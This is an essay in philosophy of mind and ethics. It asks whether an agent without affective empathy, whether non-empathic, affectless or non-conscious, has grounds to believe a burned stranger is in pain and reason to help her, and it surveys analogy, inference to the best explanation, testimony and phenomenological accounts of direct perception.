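# Whether an agent without empathy has grounds to value other minds

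## The question and the kind of agent it concerns

The problem of other minds is the question of how anyone can know, or justifiably believe, that other beings think and feel. A separate question, in moral philosophy, is why anyone should care about interests other than their own. In daily life, empathy seems to settle both. A person who winces at someone's injury rarely doubts that the other is hurt, and usually wants to help. An agent that can work out what others feel but doesn't share those feelings would need some other ground for believing the feelings exist and some other reason to care about them, and it isn't obvious that there is either.

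Suppose a stranger in a shared kitchen picks up an iron pan, not knowing that it has just come out of the oven. An agent standing next to her correctly predicts that she will drop it, swear, hold her hand under the cold tap and tell anyone who asks that she's fine, but the agent feels nothing throughout.

Does this agent have grounds to believe that she is in pain? And does her pain give it a reason to help, say by fetching ice? Its success at prediction does not answer the first question, since a forecaster can predict a storm without supposing that the storm feels anything. Answering yes to the first question does not settle the second, because someone could be certain of her pain and still ask why it should matter to them. The questions are connected, though, because if she feels nothing, she has no pain that could give the agent a reason to help. It might still have another reason to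 act, such as saving the pan.

The German philosopher Max Scheler drew a similar distinction using the example of a crying child, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* recounts. An observer might see the child's face without seeing distress in it, see the distress and remain indifferent, or see it and respond with feeling. Scheler associated the word "empathy" with the second case and kept "sympathy" for the emotional response in the third. On his usage the agent in the kitchen may not lack empathy, so an argument that relies on the word needs to define it first.

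### Working out, sharing and caring

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Earlier writers such as David Hume, who called human minds mirrors to one another, had discussed the same phenomena under the name of sympathy. Some later psychologists used the word "empathy" very loosely. Ezra Stotland's 1969 definition covers any emotional reaction to perceiving another's emotion, including envy and delight at someone's misfortune.

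Cognitive empathy here means working out what someone else thinks or feels, by any method, without having to share it. Affective empathy means feeling something like what someone else feels because they feel it. Concern means wanting someone else's good for their own sake, whether or not one shares their feelings. Many authors call this sympathy or empathic concern.

Cognitive empathy, affective empathy and concern can each occur without the others, or very nearly. In *Empathy and Intersubjectivity*, the philosopher Joshua May (2017) mentions the sadist who works out what other people care about in order to harm and manipulate them. The sadist needs cognitive empathy for this, but not shared suffering or concern. May also says he might sympathize with a woman giving birth without thinking he feels anything like her pain, which is concern without affective empathy. Concern can also occur without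 cognitive empathy, as when a visitor wants an unconscious patient to recover but has no idea what, if anything, she is thinking or feeling.

Affective empathy can occur without concern, as when people are too overwhelmed by another's suffering to feel concern for them. It is harder to find affective empathy without any understanding of the other person. A newborn who cries on hearing another newborn cry presumably understands nothing about the other's state, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as emotional contagion. It reserves "proper" empathy for someone who is at least dimly aware that the feeling comes from attending to another person. On that stricter definition, affective empathy includes a little cognitive empathy. The agent in the kitchen lacks affective empathy on either definition, because it neither catches others' feelings nor knowingly shares them.

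Personal distress is another reaction that is easy to confuse with concern. If the stranger's cry simply makes a bystander feel bad, leaving the room would relieve the bystander as much as helping the stranger would. An agent without affective empathy could still have this reaction, just as a person can dislike a car alarm. To exclude this motive, the agent in this case is stipulated to feel nothing.

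### Three agents that might be standing there

"Feels nothing" has an important ambiguity. It could mean that the agent feels nothing *about her*, that it has never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant, or that it has no experience at all.

A *non-empathic agent* has feelings of its own and cognitive empathy, but no affective empathy. If it had picked up the pan itself, it would have been in pain. It therefore knows what a burn is like and what burns make it do, and it can use that knowledge to think about her. It also has a stake in its own future comfort, so a philosopher can argue that if its own pain matters, hers should too.

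An *affectless agent* is conscious, thinks and perceives, but has no pleasant or unpleasant feelings. It sees the stranger's reddened skin and hears her swearing. If it picked up the pan, it might register the heat and let go, but this would not be bad for it in the way that pain is bad for her. Such an agent resembles Mary, the neuroscientist in philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who grew up in a black-and-white room and does not know what it is like to see red. The affectless agent may know every textbook fact about burns, but it is unclear whether it understands what it is attributing to the stranger when it says "pain". This question does not arise for the non-empathic agent.

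A *non-conscious agent* reasons and acts but has no experience. Many philosophers think that something without experience can still believe and want things, in which case it makes sense to ask about its grounds and reasons. Helton (2021), in *Epistemological Solipsism as a Route to External World Skepticism*, notes that zombies, the imaginary physical and functional duplicates of conscious beings that lack consciousness, are widely supposed to have beliefs, desires and other sophisticated mental states. She contrasts them with what she calls faux-folk, which only look as though they have minds and have no more mental life than a toaster. The non-conscious agent resembles the zombie in having beliefs and desires, though it need not be a copy of a human being.

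An argument that works for one of these agents can fail for another. In the old argument from analogy, I reason that I behave like that when I am in pain, and she is behaving like that, so she is probably in pain. The non-empathic agent can use this argument. The affectless agent can't, because it has never been in pain and the first premise is therefore false in its case. For the non-conscious agent, the argument if anything supports the opposite conclusion, since its own behaviour of this kind occurs without experience and, by analogy, so does hers. Likewise, if caring about anything requires feeling, an affectless agent cares about nothing. A theory that derives all reasons from what an agent cares about would then give it no reason to help her, or even to protect its own hand.

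### What a responsive body adds

Most human onlookers draw conclusions about the stranger, but they also flinch or pull back their own hand. "Embodied access" is the idea that this bodily mirroring of another's face, posture and movement is itself a way of knowing the other's mind. The German philosopher Theodor Lipps gave an influential version in the early twentieth century. On his account, an observer who sees an angry face tends to imitate it, and the imitation brings with it something of the anger. Because she does not notice that she is imitating, she seems to see the anger in the other's face.

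Simulation theorists, who hold that people understand others by using their own minds as a model, revived this idea in the 1980s. The later discovery of mirror neurons seemed to support it, because some of the brain areas active when a person performs an action are also active when she watches someone else perform it. Recognizing an emotion and having it also share some brain areas. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia are an extreme case. May cites one, Fiona Torrance, who reported that an unexpected torture scene in a film felt like a beating to her own body.

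How much knowledge the resonance provides is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics think that it presupposes an understanding of the other person and so cannot be the source of that understanding. The neuroscientist Jean Decety has argued that observers respond to another's pain as a sign of threat, something to withdraw from, and not to how the pain feels. The response also varies with how close the observer feels to the sufferer and whether the observer thinks the pain is deserved. Scheler and others in the phenomenological tradition, which starts by describing experience as people live it, accept that we have direct access to others through their expressive bodies but deny that this access works by inner copying.

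Bodily resonance also differs somewhat from affective empathy, since a body could mimic a wince without any feeling. An agent without empathy might therefore have some embodied access to other minds, while an agent without a suitable body would have to treat a stranger's wince purely as a sign to interpret.

### Solipsism in thought and in action

Metaphysical solipsism is the view that only one's own mind exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds* points out that the last survivor of a nuclear war could correctly believe that hers was the only mind left without being a solipsist, because she would be alone only by chance. According to the article, a thoroughgoing solipsist cannot make sense of experiences other than his own, because by "pain" he means "my pain".

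Epistemic solipsism makes the weaker claim that one's own mind is the only one that can be known to exist. Even if this is true, the stranger may really be in agony. Helton motivates the view with a scenario in which everyone else is an illusion that looks, sounds, feels and smells like a person but has no mental life. The agent's predictions about the burned hand would all come true in that scenario, even though there would be no pain.

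A practical solipsist accepts that others are real but decides what to do as if only its own interests counted. It can agree that a stranger is in pain and still conclude that this gives it no reason to act. Calling this solipsism takes a side, because it suggests that the indifferent agent has failed to take in a fact. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued for something like this in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), as William Thomas recounts in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* (2026). An opponent would say that the agent has taken in all the facts and does not care.

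### Reasons, and valuing someone for her own sake

That dispute depends on what a reason is. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act or attitude. A motivating reason is a consideration someone acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister considering a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. If a corrupt minister introduces it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that benefit is her motivating reason.

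The question about the burned hand concerns normative reasons, the considerations that count in favour of an action. The agent's feelings do not move it to fetch ice, but that is a fact about its motivation, and there may still be a reason for it to fetch some. Even if her pain is such a reason, the agent need not always help, because a stronger reason could outweigh it. Similarly, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, even when the embarrassment it would cause is a stronger reason not to.

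The debate over internal and external reasons concerns whether an agent that doesn't care about other minds could still have a reason to value them. An internal reason is one that the agent could reach by sound deliberation from what it already cares about. An agent that wants others to think well of it, for example, has an internal reason to help them. An external reason would apply whatever the agent cared about. The British philosopher Bernard Williams held that all reasons are internal. The amoralist, who fully understands moral claims but is not moved by them, illustrates the issue.

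Reasons also differ in content. An agent-relative reason refers to the agent who has it ("it would help me"), while an agent-neutral reason is a reason for anyone ("it would stop someone's pain").

An agent can have a reason to help the stranger without having a reason to value *her*. Suppose she is the cook and the agent wants its dinner. It will treat her hand with care, but it will lose interest in the hand as soon as another cook arrives. The agent values her only for her use. Valuing her for her own sake means treating her good as worth wanting even when nothing else comes of it.

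Wanting another's good for its own sake and wanting it for a selfish reason can produce identical behaviour, so they are hard to tell apart from outside. The psychologist Daniel Batson tried to separate them in a set of experiments where people watched someone receive electric shocks and could offer to take his place. Batson varied how easily they could leave instead. Anyone who wanted only to end their own discomfort should have left when leaving was easy, but people in whom Batson had induced strong concern remained willing to help even then. Critics reply that each experiment rules out only a particular selfish explanation. Batson also did not select participants who lacked affective empathy, so his results bear on whether people ever want another's good for its own sake, and much less on whether an agent that does not share others' feelings could.

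Wanting someone's good may not be the only way to value her for her own sake. In *Sociality and Solitude*, David Velleman sides with Kant in tying morality more to valuing people's personhood than to promoting their interests or feeling their pain. If he is right, an agent without empathy might owe a stranger a kind of regard that has little to do with helping her or sharing her feelings.

### The positions

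Many of the philosophers in this debate address only one of the two questions. On the first, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Stuart Mill's argument from analogy, Robert Pargetter's argument that minds best explain behaviour, John McDowell's defence of direct perception, and Stanley Cavell's proposal that our basic relation to others is acknowledgement rather than knowledge. On the second, May discusses Kantians and utilitarians, who ground morality in reason, alongside Arthur Schopenhauer, who grounded it in compassion. The answers below apply to an agent without empathy.

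| Position | Does it have grounds to believe she is in pain? | Does her pain give it a reason to help? |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic solipsism | It cannot know that she feels anything | Not addressed |
| Analogy (Mill) | Yes, from its own experience of pain | Not addressed |
| Best explanation (Pargetter) | Yes, pain explains her behaviour better than the rival hypotheses | Not addressed |
| Direct perception (Scheler, McDowell) | Yes, it can see that she is in pain | Seeing her pain is compatible with indifference |
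| Acknowledgement (Cavell) | Asking for proof mistakes what is at issue | It has a responsibility to acknowledge her humanity in how it treats her |
| Practical solipsism | Yes | No, unless helping serves its own interests |
| Reason-based morality (Nagel, Kantians, utilitarians) | Taken for granted | Yes, whatever it happens to feel |
| Desire-based reasons (followers of Hume) | Taken for granted | Only if helping serves something it wants |
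| Compassion (Schopenhauer) | Taken for granted | Acting for her sake requires identifying with her to some extent |

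## Inferring that other minds exist

Even if the agent in the kitchen could feel the stranger's pain, it would not know directly that the pain was the stranger's. In the 2014 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alec Hyslop imagines someone "plugged in" to another person's mental states. She would know directly that she was feeling a pain, but she would still need evidence that it was anyone else's. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer, quoted in the encyclopedia's current entry, wrote that telepathy is in this respect "no better than the telephone". Onlookers have to infer what someone else feels from their own experience, whether or not they wince. Many philosophers think that ordinary reasoning from behaviour can justify this inference.

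### Mill's argument from analogy

John Stuart Mill gave the classic version in 1865. He asked how he knew that the walking, speaking figures around him had sensations and thoughts, and his answer had two premises:

1. Other people have bodies like mine, and I know in my own case that such a body is the antecedent condition of feelings.
2. Other people show the acts and outward signs that, as I know from experience, feelings cause in me.

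Mill argues that other people probably have feelings because, in his own case, changes to his body cause feelings and those feelings cause behaviour. A non-empathic agent can reason the same way. If it sees a stranger's burned skin and hears her swearing, it can remember the pain of its own burns and infer that she is probably in pain too. It doesn't have to feel anything about her to make this inference, so Mill's argument doesn't depend on affective empathy.

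One objection is that nobody can check the conclusion. It is logically impossible for the agent to feel the stranger's pain, because any pain it felt would be its own. Hyslop replies that scientists accept many hypotheses they will never be able to check directly. Their obstacle is practical rather than logical, but he sees no reason why that should change how well the evidence supports the conclusion. He and Frank Jackson had also pointed out in 1972 that a conclusion that could be directly verified could equally be directly refuted. If the possibility of verification would count for the argument, the possibility of refutation would count against it, so losing both does not weaken the argument. It seems right that a conclusion can be well supported even if no one will ever confirm it.

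The more persistent objection is that the argument generalizes from a single case. In *Analogies and Other Minds*, Benham quotes the philosopher John Dupré, who compares it to coming across a radio and concluding that all hard rectangular objects make complicated noises. Ayer replied that each of us has observed thousands of links between feeling and behaviour. But each person has observed these links only in themselves. In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, Sober (2000) compares such observations to balls drawn from one urn and asks how they could reveal what is in another.

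Hyslop and Jackson defended the argument differently, accepting that it rests on one case but denying that this is a fault. An investigator needs many cases only when a single case cannot establish that one thing causes another. Benham gives the example of chemists, who draw conclusions about gold from an experiment on one lump because they have reason to expect other lumps to be the same.

Hyslop later revised the argument to start from the brain states that cause pain in the person making the argument. Inferring the stranger's pain from her swearing assumes that like effects have like causes, which is not generally true, since an actor can swear and clutch a healthy hand. Hyslop's version needs only the safer principle that like causes have like effects. By that principle, if the stranger's brain is in the same sort of state, she has the same sort of feeling.

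This is an improvement, but the agent can experiment only on itself. It can discover that a burn causes pain and a painkiller removes it. If its pain also depended on something that no one else had, the tests wouldn't reveal this, because that thing would be present in every test.

### When one case is enough

Sober's solution is to ask how the two cases are related. Someone with a belly button can safely conclude that other people have one, but someone who owns a purple bow tie should not conclude that other people own one, even though each has observed just one example. Similarly, a thousand balls from one urn give no information about an unrelated urn, but even one ball is informative if someone filled both urns from the same source.

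For human beings, the shared source is ancestry. Suppose two related people both wince when burned, and that either pain or some painless mechanism could produce the wince. If their ancestors lacked the behaviour, one evolutionary change is enough to explain why both now have pain, whereas pain in one and the painless mechanism in the other would require at least two. Sober also gives a probabilistic version. Assume that a descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it than if its ancestor lacked it, that no outcome is certain, and that lineages evolve independently once they separate. It follows that

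$$P(\text{I have pain} \mid \text{she has pain}) > P(\text{I have pain} \mid \text{she has the painless mechanism}).$$

An agent's own pain is therefore evidence of hers, though Sober acknowledges that the inequality does not show how much more probable it makes hers. The inference also depends on knowing that traits like pain run in families, and someone who began with no opinions about other minds might have no way to find that out. Sober accepts these limits because he is asking whether one's own case should affect beliefs about others, not whether it could refute a sceptic unaided.

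On Sober's account, the agent's origins matter. If it is human, it shares ancestors with the stranger, so what it feels when burned is good evidence of what she feels. He thinks that extrapolating from one's own case has no such basis for extraterrestrials that evolved independently of us, and arguably none for computers. The inference is also weaker if we know that two individuals produce the same behaviour with different neural machinery. The brain of a human agent without affective empathy presumably differs from the stranger's, but this weakens the inference only if the difference affects how each of them comes to feel pain.

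Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein's account of how people learn mental concepts, had already raised a more basic objection in 1958. According to Matthews (2010), he told a symposium of the American Philosophical Association that the argument's most fundamental error was assuming "that one learns from one's own case what thinking, feeling, sensation are". If "pain" simply means what I feel, it is unclear what it would mean to suppose that someone else has it. The argument for other minds would then start from a position in which I could not even think about them.

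Sober replies in a footnote that someone may fix the meaning of "pain" by applying it to experiences he has had, without settling whether the word also applies to other people, or to himself tomorrow. I can learn the word "gold" from one ring and then wonder whether yours is gold. Malcolm would answer that we can both look at a ring but not at a pain. Still, Mill's argument doesn't strictly need his assumption. An agent could learn the word "pain" in public, from people who applied it to everyone who was hurt, and then use its own case only as evidence of what goes on when the word applies.

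The other two agents have less to argue from. The affectless agent cannot appeal to pain, but it has visual experience, so it can argue by analogy that she sees the red mark on her hand much as it does. That would give it grounds to believe that she has experiences, though not yet that she is suffering.

The non-conscious agent can infer only from its own lack of experience, and Sober's urns show how much weight this should carry. If the agent is human in every respect except consciousness, its own case is strong evidence that the stranger feels nothing. If its origin and construction are completely different, its own case is nearly irrelevant, and it should look for another kind of argument.

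### Pain as the best explanation

Robert Pargetter offered another kind of argument in 1984. *The Hypothesis of Other Minds* (Stemmer, 1987) describes his example of a man with a deep, bleeding cut in one hand. The man clutches it with the other, looks pale and tense, groans, and says "I am in pain". Pargetter argued that the best explanation is that the man is in pain, and that his pain is much like anyone else's in similar circumstances. Physicists have the same sort of reason for believing in electrons, and on Pargetter's view it doesn't require anyone to appeal to their own pain.

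He considered three rival explanations and rejected them all as implausible: that God works other people like puppets, that I am the only person whose behaviour has mental causes, and that other people have mental states of an entirely different nature from mine. The puppet hypothesis adds a deceiver whose purposes would need explaining. If I am unique, there must be some reason why one human body out of billions works differently from the others. The third explanation is harder to dismiss from behaviour alone. If the stranger's burn put her in a state that made her drop the pan and swear but did not hurt, she would behave in exactly the same way.

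Stemmer proposed a fourth rival explanation. A full explanation of the injured man's behavior has to include his nervous system, since cutting certain nerve pathways often reduces groaning. But any theory that includes both neural states and pains can be replaced by one without pains, in which the neural states cause the clutching and groaning directly. The new theory predicts everything the old one did with fewer unobservable entities. It also accounts for the words "I am in pain", because neural states can cause those too. Stemmer concluded that the new theory is the better explanation by the usual scientific standard of simplicity.

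Stemmer applied this to everyone, including himself. In his view, when he is in pain he is "merely in a particular neurological state". On either of two readings, this gives the non-empathic agent no reason to doubt that the stranger is in pain. If being in pain is the same thing as being in that neural state, then the stranger is in pain, because she is in that state. If the claim is that nobody ever hurts, the agent has excellent evidence against it from having burned itself before. The worrying hypothesis, that the agent hurts and the stranger doesn't, lacks the simplicity that made Stemmer's proposal attractive, because it needs one rule for the agent and another for everyone else.

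This answer appeals to the agent's own pain, which Pargetter wanted to avoid. Andrew Melnyk objected in 1994 that Pargetter could not avoid it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Melnyk argued that observing gross behaviour does not justify belief in other minds unless people also draw on what they know from their own case, which makes minds unlike electrons. The objection is clearest for what Hyslop calls the hurtfulness of pain. Explaining the stranger's behaviour requires something that burns cause and that makes her drop pans, but it is hard to see why that thing has to hurt unless one already knows from one's own case that it does.

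Benham agrees, and thinks the two arguments need each other. Analogy makes it plausible from the start that conscious states lie behind other people's behaviour, and inference to the best explanation is a way to test that idea against its competitors. He also considers the possibility that conscious states cause nothing. In that case they couldn't explain behaviour, but other people might still have them, so analogy might support a belief in other minds even if inference to the best explanation could not.

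### Felt pain, or something that does its job

Whether Melnyk's objection matters depends on what pain is. Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects. On their view, the pain of a burn is whatever inner state is typically caused by burns and typically leads to wincing and crying out. If they are right, there is no further question of whether the state hurts, and Pargetter's argument gives all three agents grounds to believe that the stranger is in pain. Hyslop objects that functionalism is a theory about minds in general, so nobody can know that it is true of other people's minds without first knowing that other people have them. It therefore can't be used to prove that they do.

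If hurting is something more than what pain does, the argument gives different results for different agents. The non-empathic agent can infer that something in the stranger plays the role of pain, remember that what plays this role in itself hurts, and conclude that the stranger's state probably hurts too.

The affectless agent can make some progress by combining the arguments. It has already inferred by analogy that the stranger has experiences. It can add that something about the burn matters to her in a way that nothing matters to the agent, because she goes to great lengths to end it and calls it awful. The best explanation may well be a kind of experience the agent has never had. Like Jackson's Mary thinking about red, the agent might not know what that experience is like, but it would have grounds to believe that it exists.

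The non-conscious agent is in the weakest position. The arguments let it infer that others have an inner state that plays pain's role, but its own inner states control its behaviour without any experience. McGinn, in *Problems of Other Minds*, separates two difficulties. The first is that human observers have limited senses, and a creature that could smell fear or taste hormones would have much better evidence. The second is a logical gap between any physical fact about a person, including facts about her brain, and her mental states. An agent with superb cognitive empathy may have overcome the first difficulty, but more physical information won't close the gap, and the non-conscious agent has no experience of its own to reason from.

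### Taking her word for it

A simpler way to find out what people feel is to hear it from them. We ordinarily learn which election result a friend is hoping for because she tells us, not by inferring it from her posture. In *Testimony and Other Minds*, Gomes (2014) argues that testimony can be a basic source of knowledge about other minds, even when we have no other source.

The obvious objection to inferring other minds from what people say is that the inference is circular. To learn something from what a person says, I have to take her words to express thoughts, which seems to require already knowing that she thinks. So someone who wonders whether other minds exist can't find out by asking. H. H. Price raised this objection in 1938, observing that communication is by definition a relation between two or more minds.

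Gomes accepts that anyone who learns from Priya that she is tired must also know that Priya is a thinker. He denies that they must know it *independently* of what she tells them. Her saying that she is tired can be the source of both pieces of knowledge. He compares this with seeing a pig in the garden. Perhaps I can know that there is a pig there only if I also know that I am perceiving and not dreaming, but seeing the pig may give me both pieces of knowledge.

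Some philosophers will regard this as circular. In *Expression, testimony, and other minds*, Parrott (2025) thinks that Gomes's argument works if testimony resembles perception, with the hearer just taking in a fact. But he prefers the view that telling someone something means giving them an assurance. On that view, the hearer has to know that the speaker intends to inform him, and he must get that knowledge from somewhere other than testimony. Parrott thinks it comes from the speaker's expressive behaviour, such as smiles, frowns and cries of pain.

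Testimony would be most valuable to the affectless agent, which has no pain of its own to argue from. But knowing that someone thinks doesn't establish that she feels. A philosopher's zombie would sincerely report pains it doesn't have, and Stemmer's neural states would produce the same reports. Testimony can also mislead in ordinary cases. The stranger in the kitchen tells anyone who asks that she's fine. An agent that relied only on her word would believe her, but she is holding her hand under the cold tap, which is a reason to doubt her.

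### How far the evidence can go

Probability helps to show what behaviour can and cannot settle. By Bayes's rule, the odds between two hypotheses after a piece of evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{pain} \mid E)}{P(\text{rival} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{pain})}{P(\text{rival})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{pain})}{P(E \mid \text{rival})}.$$

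Suppose the agent is considering three hypotheses about the stranger. She may be in pain. She may be a perfect duplicate of someone in pain that behaves identically but feels nothing. Or she may feel nothing and have protective reflexes that make her drop hot pans and cool her hand, but nothing that would lead her to talk about feelings. The next morning she remarks, unprompted, that the throbbing kept her awake. The agent thinks this remark is fifty times less likely on the reflex hypothesis than on either of the others. The numbers below are invented.

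| Hypothesis | Probability before the remark | Probability of the remark if the hypothesis is true | Probability after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 45% | 50% | 88% |
| Perfect duplicate without feeling | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| Reflexes without feeling | 50% | 1% | 2% |

The odds of pain against mere reflexes began at 9 to 10, and one remark multiplied them by fifty, to 45 to 1. The remark left the odds of pain against the perfect duplicate at 9 to 1. Nothing she does can change those odds, because the duplicate hypothesis by design predicts exactly the same behaviour as the pain hypothesis. Even if further evidence eliminated the reflex hypothesis completely, the probability of pain would never rise above 90%.

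The remark multiplies the odds by fifty only if there is no other reason for it. If the stranger could have picked up talk of throbbing from other people and repeated it without feeling anything, the remark would be more likely under the reflex hypothesis and therefore weaker evidence. For the same reason, a second remark wouldn't multiply the odds by another fifty if whatever produced the first was likely to produce more of them.

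The case against the perfect duplicate therefore depends entirely on the starting odds. Stemmer's appeal to simplicity is an argument about these odds, since he grants that his theory and its rival predict the same behaviour. Benham, following Melnyk, thinks the agent's own case favours the conscious hypothesis from the start. In Sober's terms, if the non-empathic agent's own pain is three times as probable given that the stranger feels pain as it is given that she doesn't, that pain alone turns even odds into 3 to 1. A non-conscious agent of human descent would similarly have to adjust the odds in the other direction. Two agents could therefore watch the same burn, reason equally well and reach different conclusions, because they began with different evidence about themselves.

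### Acting on a probability

An agent that is 88% confident that a stranger is in pain still has to decide whether to fetch ice for her. The standard way to make decisions under uncertainty is to multiply the importance of each possible outcome by its probability. If we assume for now that other people's pain matters, the agent's remaining doubt reduces the weight of the stranger's pain by only 12%.

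Suppose the burn, if she feels it, has a weight of 100, the ice would relieve all of the pain, and fetching it is a nuisance with a weight of 5. If the agent is 88% confident that she feels it, her possible pain has a weight of 88, and the agent should fetch the ice. An affectless or non-conscious agent might be only 10% confident, but her possible pain would still have a weight of 10, so it should fetch the ice too. The nuisance outweighs her possible pain only if the agent's confidence falls below 5%. People already reason this way about whether anyone is there at all. A demolition crew that thought there was a one in ten chance that someone was asleep in a building would not knock it down, even though it was probably empty.

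Doubt about other minds can still change what an agent should do. If two people are equally burned and the agent has only enough ice for one, it should give the ice to the one it is more confident can feel the burn. The agent may also doubt that a possibility should always count in strict proportion to its probability, especially when the probability is tiny. Otherwise, a one-in-a-billion chance that kettles suffer might seem to matter if there were enough kettles. But this worry concerns very remote possibilities, and none of the arguments above makes a burned human being's pain that unlikely.

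Epistemic solipsism therefore supports practical solipsism much less than it may seem to. An agent can accept that it will never *know* that the stranger is in pain and still think it likely enough to act on. Doubt would justify ignoring her pain only if the agent were practically certain that she feels nothing. Claiming that no probability can be given doesn't help, because ignoring her pain amounts to treating the probability as zero.

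## Perceiving and acknowledging others rather than inferring them

In *Empathy and direct social perception*, Dan Zahavi recalls Aron Gurwitsch's remark that in ordinary life we never have to decide whether the people we meet in the street are real people or automatons. We are far more certain that they have minds than we are of well-confirmed scientific hypotheses, and Gurwitsch wondered where this certainty came from. Analogy and inference to the best explanation can't easily account for it, since at best they show that other people very probably have minds.

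Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, and some followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein, think that we first meet other people by perceiving and responding to them, and that the certainty doesn't come from inference. When the stranger drops the pan, an ordinary onlooker sees that she is hurt. An agent that saw only a moving body and had to infer a mind behind it might reach the right conclusion every time, but on this view it would still lack the normal ground for treating her as real.

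### Scheler's case against analogy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Max Scheler denied two starting assumptions of the argument from analogy: that each of us is at first sure only of our own mind, and that we have no access to anyone else's.

He also thought the analogy was poor, as Zahavi explains in *Beyond Empathy*. I know my own wince mainly by feeling it and a stranger's by seeing it, and the feeling of a tightening muscle doesn't resemble the sight of one. We can also recognize suffering in a bird or a fish, whose body is very unlike a human one. Even a perfect analogy would show only that my own mind was also present in the other body.

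None of this seems to defeat the argument from analogy. People learn from mirrors what their faces do when they hurt, and an injured bird protects its injury much as an injured person does, though their bodies differ in shape. As for the last objection, someone who infers from her own kidneys that a stranger has kidneys doesn't conclude that the stranger has *her* kidneys. Whether she can think about the stranger's pain in the same way is a harder question, and Wittgenstein thought she couldn't.

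In *The Nature of Sympathy* (1913), Scheler holds that we perceive other people's feelings in their expressions. He wrote that we believe ourselves "directly acquainted with another person's joy in his laughter" and with his shame in his blushing. We see an "expressive unity", and it takes a further effort of abstraction to divide it into a bodily movement and a feeling. Zahavi gives the examples of a groan of pain, a handshake and a kiss. Few people could separate the lip movement in a kiss from what is psychological about it.

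### Seeing anger without sharing it

If seeing someone's pain meant feeling some of it, an agent without affective empathy could never see it. Theodor Lipps's imitation theory had this consequence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has defended a similar view, that I can recognize an emotion in you only by undergoing it myself or trying to reproduce it.

Zahavi's *Empathy, Embodiment and Interpersonal Understanding* (2010) collects the phenomenologists' objections to the idea that we recognize feelings by imitating them. If that were so, the imitated feeling would have to come first. But Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, pointed out that I don't have to become furious to recognize the fury in an attacker's face. I am more likely to become frightened, and only because I have already recognized it. Scheler noted that we can tell a dog is happy to see us from its wagging tail, though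 we have no tail to wag. Husserl's student Edith Stein added that catching a feeling, as Lipps described it, explains why I have the feeling but not how I come to understand that someone else does. People can walk into a bar and catch its cheerful mood without noticing anyone in particular.

Scheler gives the example of a father and mother standing beside the body of their child. They feel the same sorrow about the same loss. A friend who joins them is aware of their sorrow but doesn't feel it himself. His awareness is directed at the parents, while their sorrow is directed at the child.

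Stein and Husserl called the friend's kind of awareness "empathy". It differs from affective empathy as defined here, because someone can have it while feeling fear, pity or nothing. It also differs from the detached reasoning that people often associate with cognitive empathy. If the phenomenologists are right, the agent in the kitchen may see that the stranger is in pain without having to infer it, even though it doesn't share the feeling.

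That conclusion depends on a description of what recognizing an emotion is like, which can't rule out imitation that happens too quickly to notice. Goldman cites evidence that people use their own experience of disgust to recognize disgust in others. The phenomenologists have shown that people can recognize a feeling without noticeably sharing it. Experiments are needed to determine whether they share it without noticing, and whether recognition depends on this.

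### What "direct" means

Husserl distinguished three ways of being aware of something. I can hear about a peach tree in blossom, look at a detailed drawing of it, or look at the tree. Only the last presents me with the tree itself. Husserl and Stein thought awareness of someone else's feelings was close to this kind of perception but not quite the same.

To illustrate Stein's view, Zahavi imagines a friend telling me that his mother has died. I see the friend's distress in his face rather than imagining it or working it out, though I don't see it the way I see the colour of his shirt. I also don't live through it as he does. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty described someone else's grief and anger in similar terms: "For him these situations are lived through, for me they are displayed." Husserl didn't regard this difference as a defect in our access to other people. If I had the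 same access to another person's pain as to my own, it would be part of me, and that person would no longer be someone else.

In *Explicating the key notions of copresence and verification*, Williams (2017) connects Husserl's use of "direct" with the two notions in the title. "Copresence" means that I am aware of more than is strictly in view, as when I see a house and not just its front wall. I can verify that the house has a back by walking round it. I can never verify the stranger's pain by feeling it, but Husserl thought that her later behaviour could still confirm what I saw. It does so if she goes on nursing the hand, but if she laughs and starts juggling the pan, I will no longer see her as hurt.

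Merleau-Ponty holds that people are connected to one another through their bodies. He describes pretending to bite the finger of a fifteen-month-old baby, who opens its mouth in response. The baby has hardly ever seen its face, and its teeth don't look like his. It feels its mouth from the inside as something to bite with, and it sees his jaw as something that can bite too. An agent with a human body could have this kind of understanding even if it shared no one's feelings, but an agent without jaws or fingers would need another way to understand others.

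Zahavi defends a modern version of the view. He calls my awareness of your emotion direct when I am aware of the emotion itself, as something present, without having to notice something else first. If I see the letter you received torn up on the floor and conclude that you are upset, my awareness is indirect. He thinks I have no more direct way of knowing that you are in pain than seeing you writhe in pain.

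The French philosopher Pierre Jacob has two main objections. One is that we often need context to recognize an emotion, for example to tell an expression of disgust from one of pain. Zahavi replies that perception can be direct and still depend on context and training. An experienced wine drinker tastes flavours that a novice misses, without inferring them. Jacob's other objection is a dilemma. If a person's emotion consists in her behaviour, the theory is a form of behaviourism, which reduces the mind to behaviour. If it doesn't, then perceiving the behaviour is not perceiving the emotion. Zahavi answers that an expression can have psychological meaning in its own right even though the emotion is more than its expression.

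This seems a fair reply to the charge of behaviourism, but it leaves open how seeing the expression amounts to seeing the emotion. The American philosopher Fred Dretske made the more modest claim that we can see *that* a person is angry without seeing her anger, provided that she wouldn't look that way to us unless she was angry. Similarly, we can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing the heat. Seeing that someone is angry may be all the agent needs.

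### Imagining a pain one does not feel

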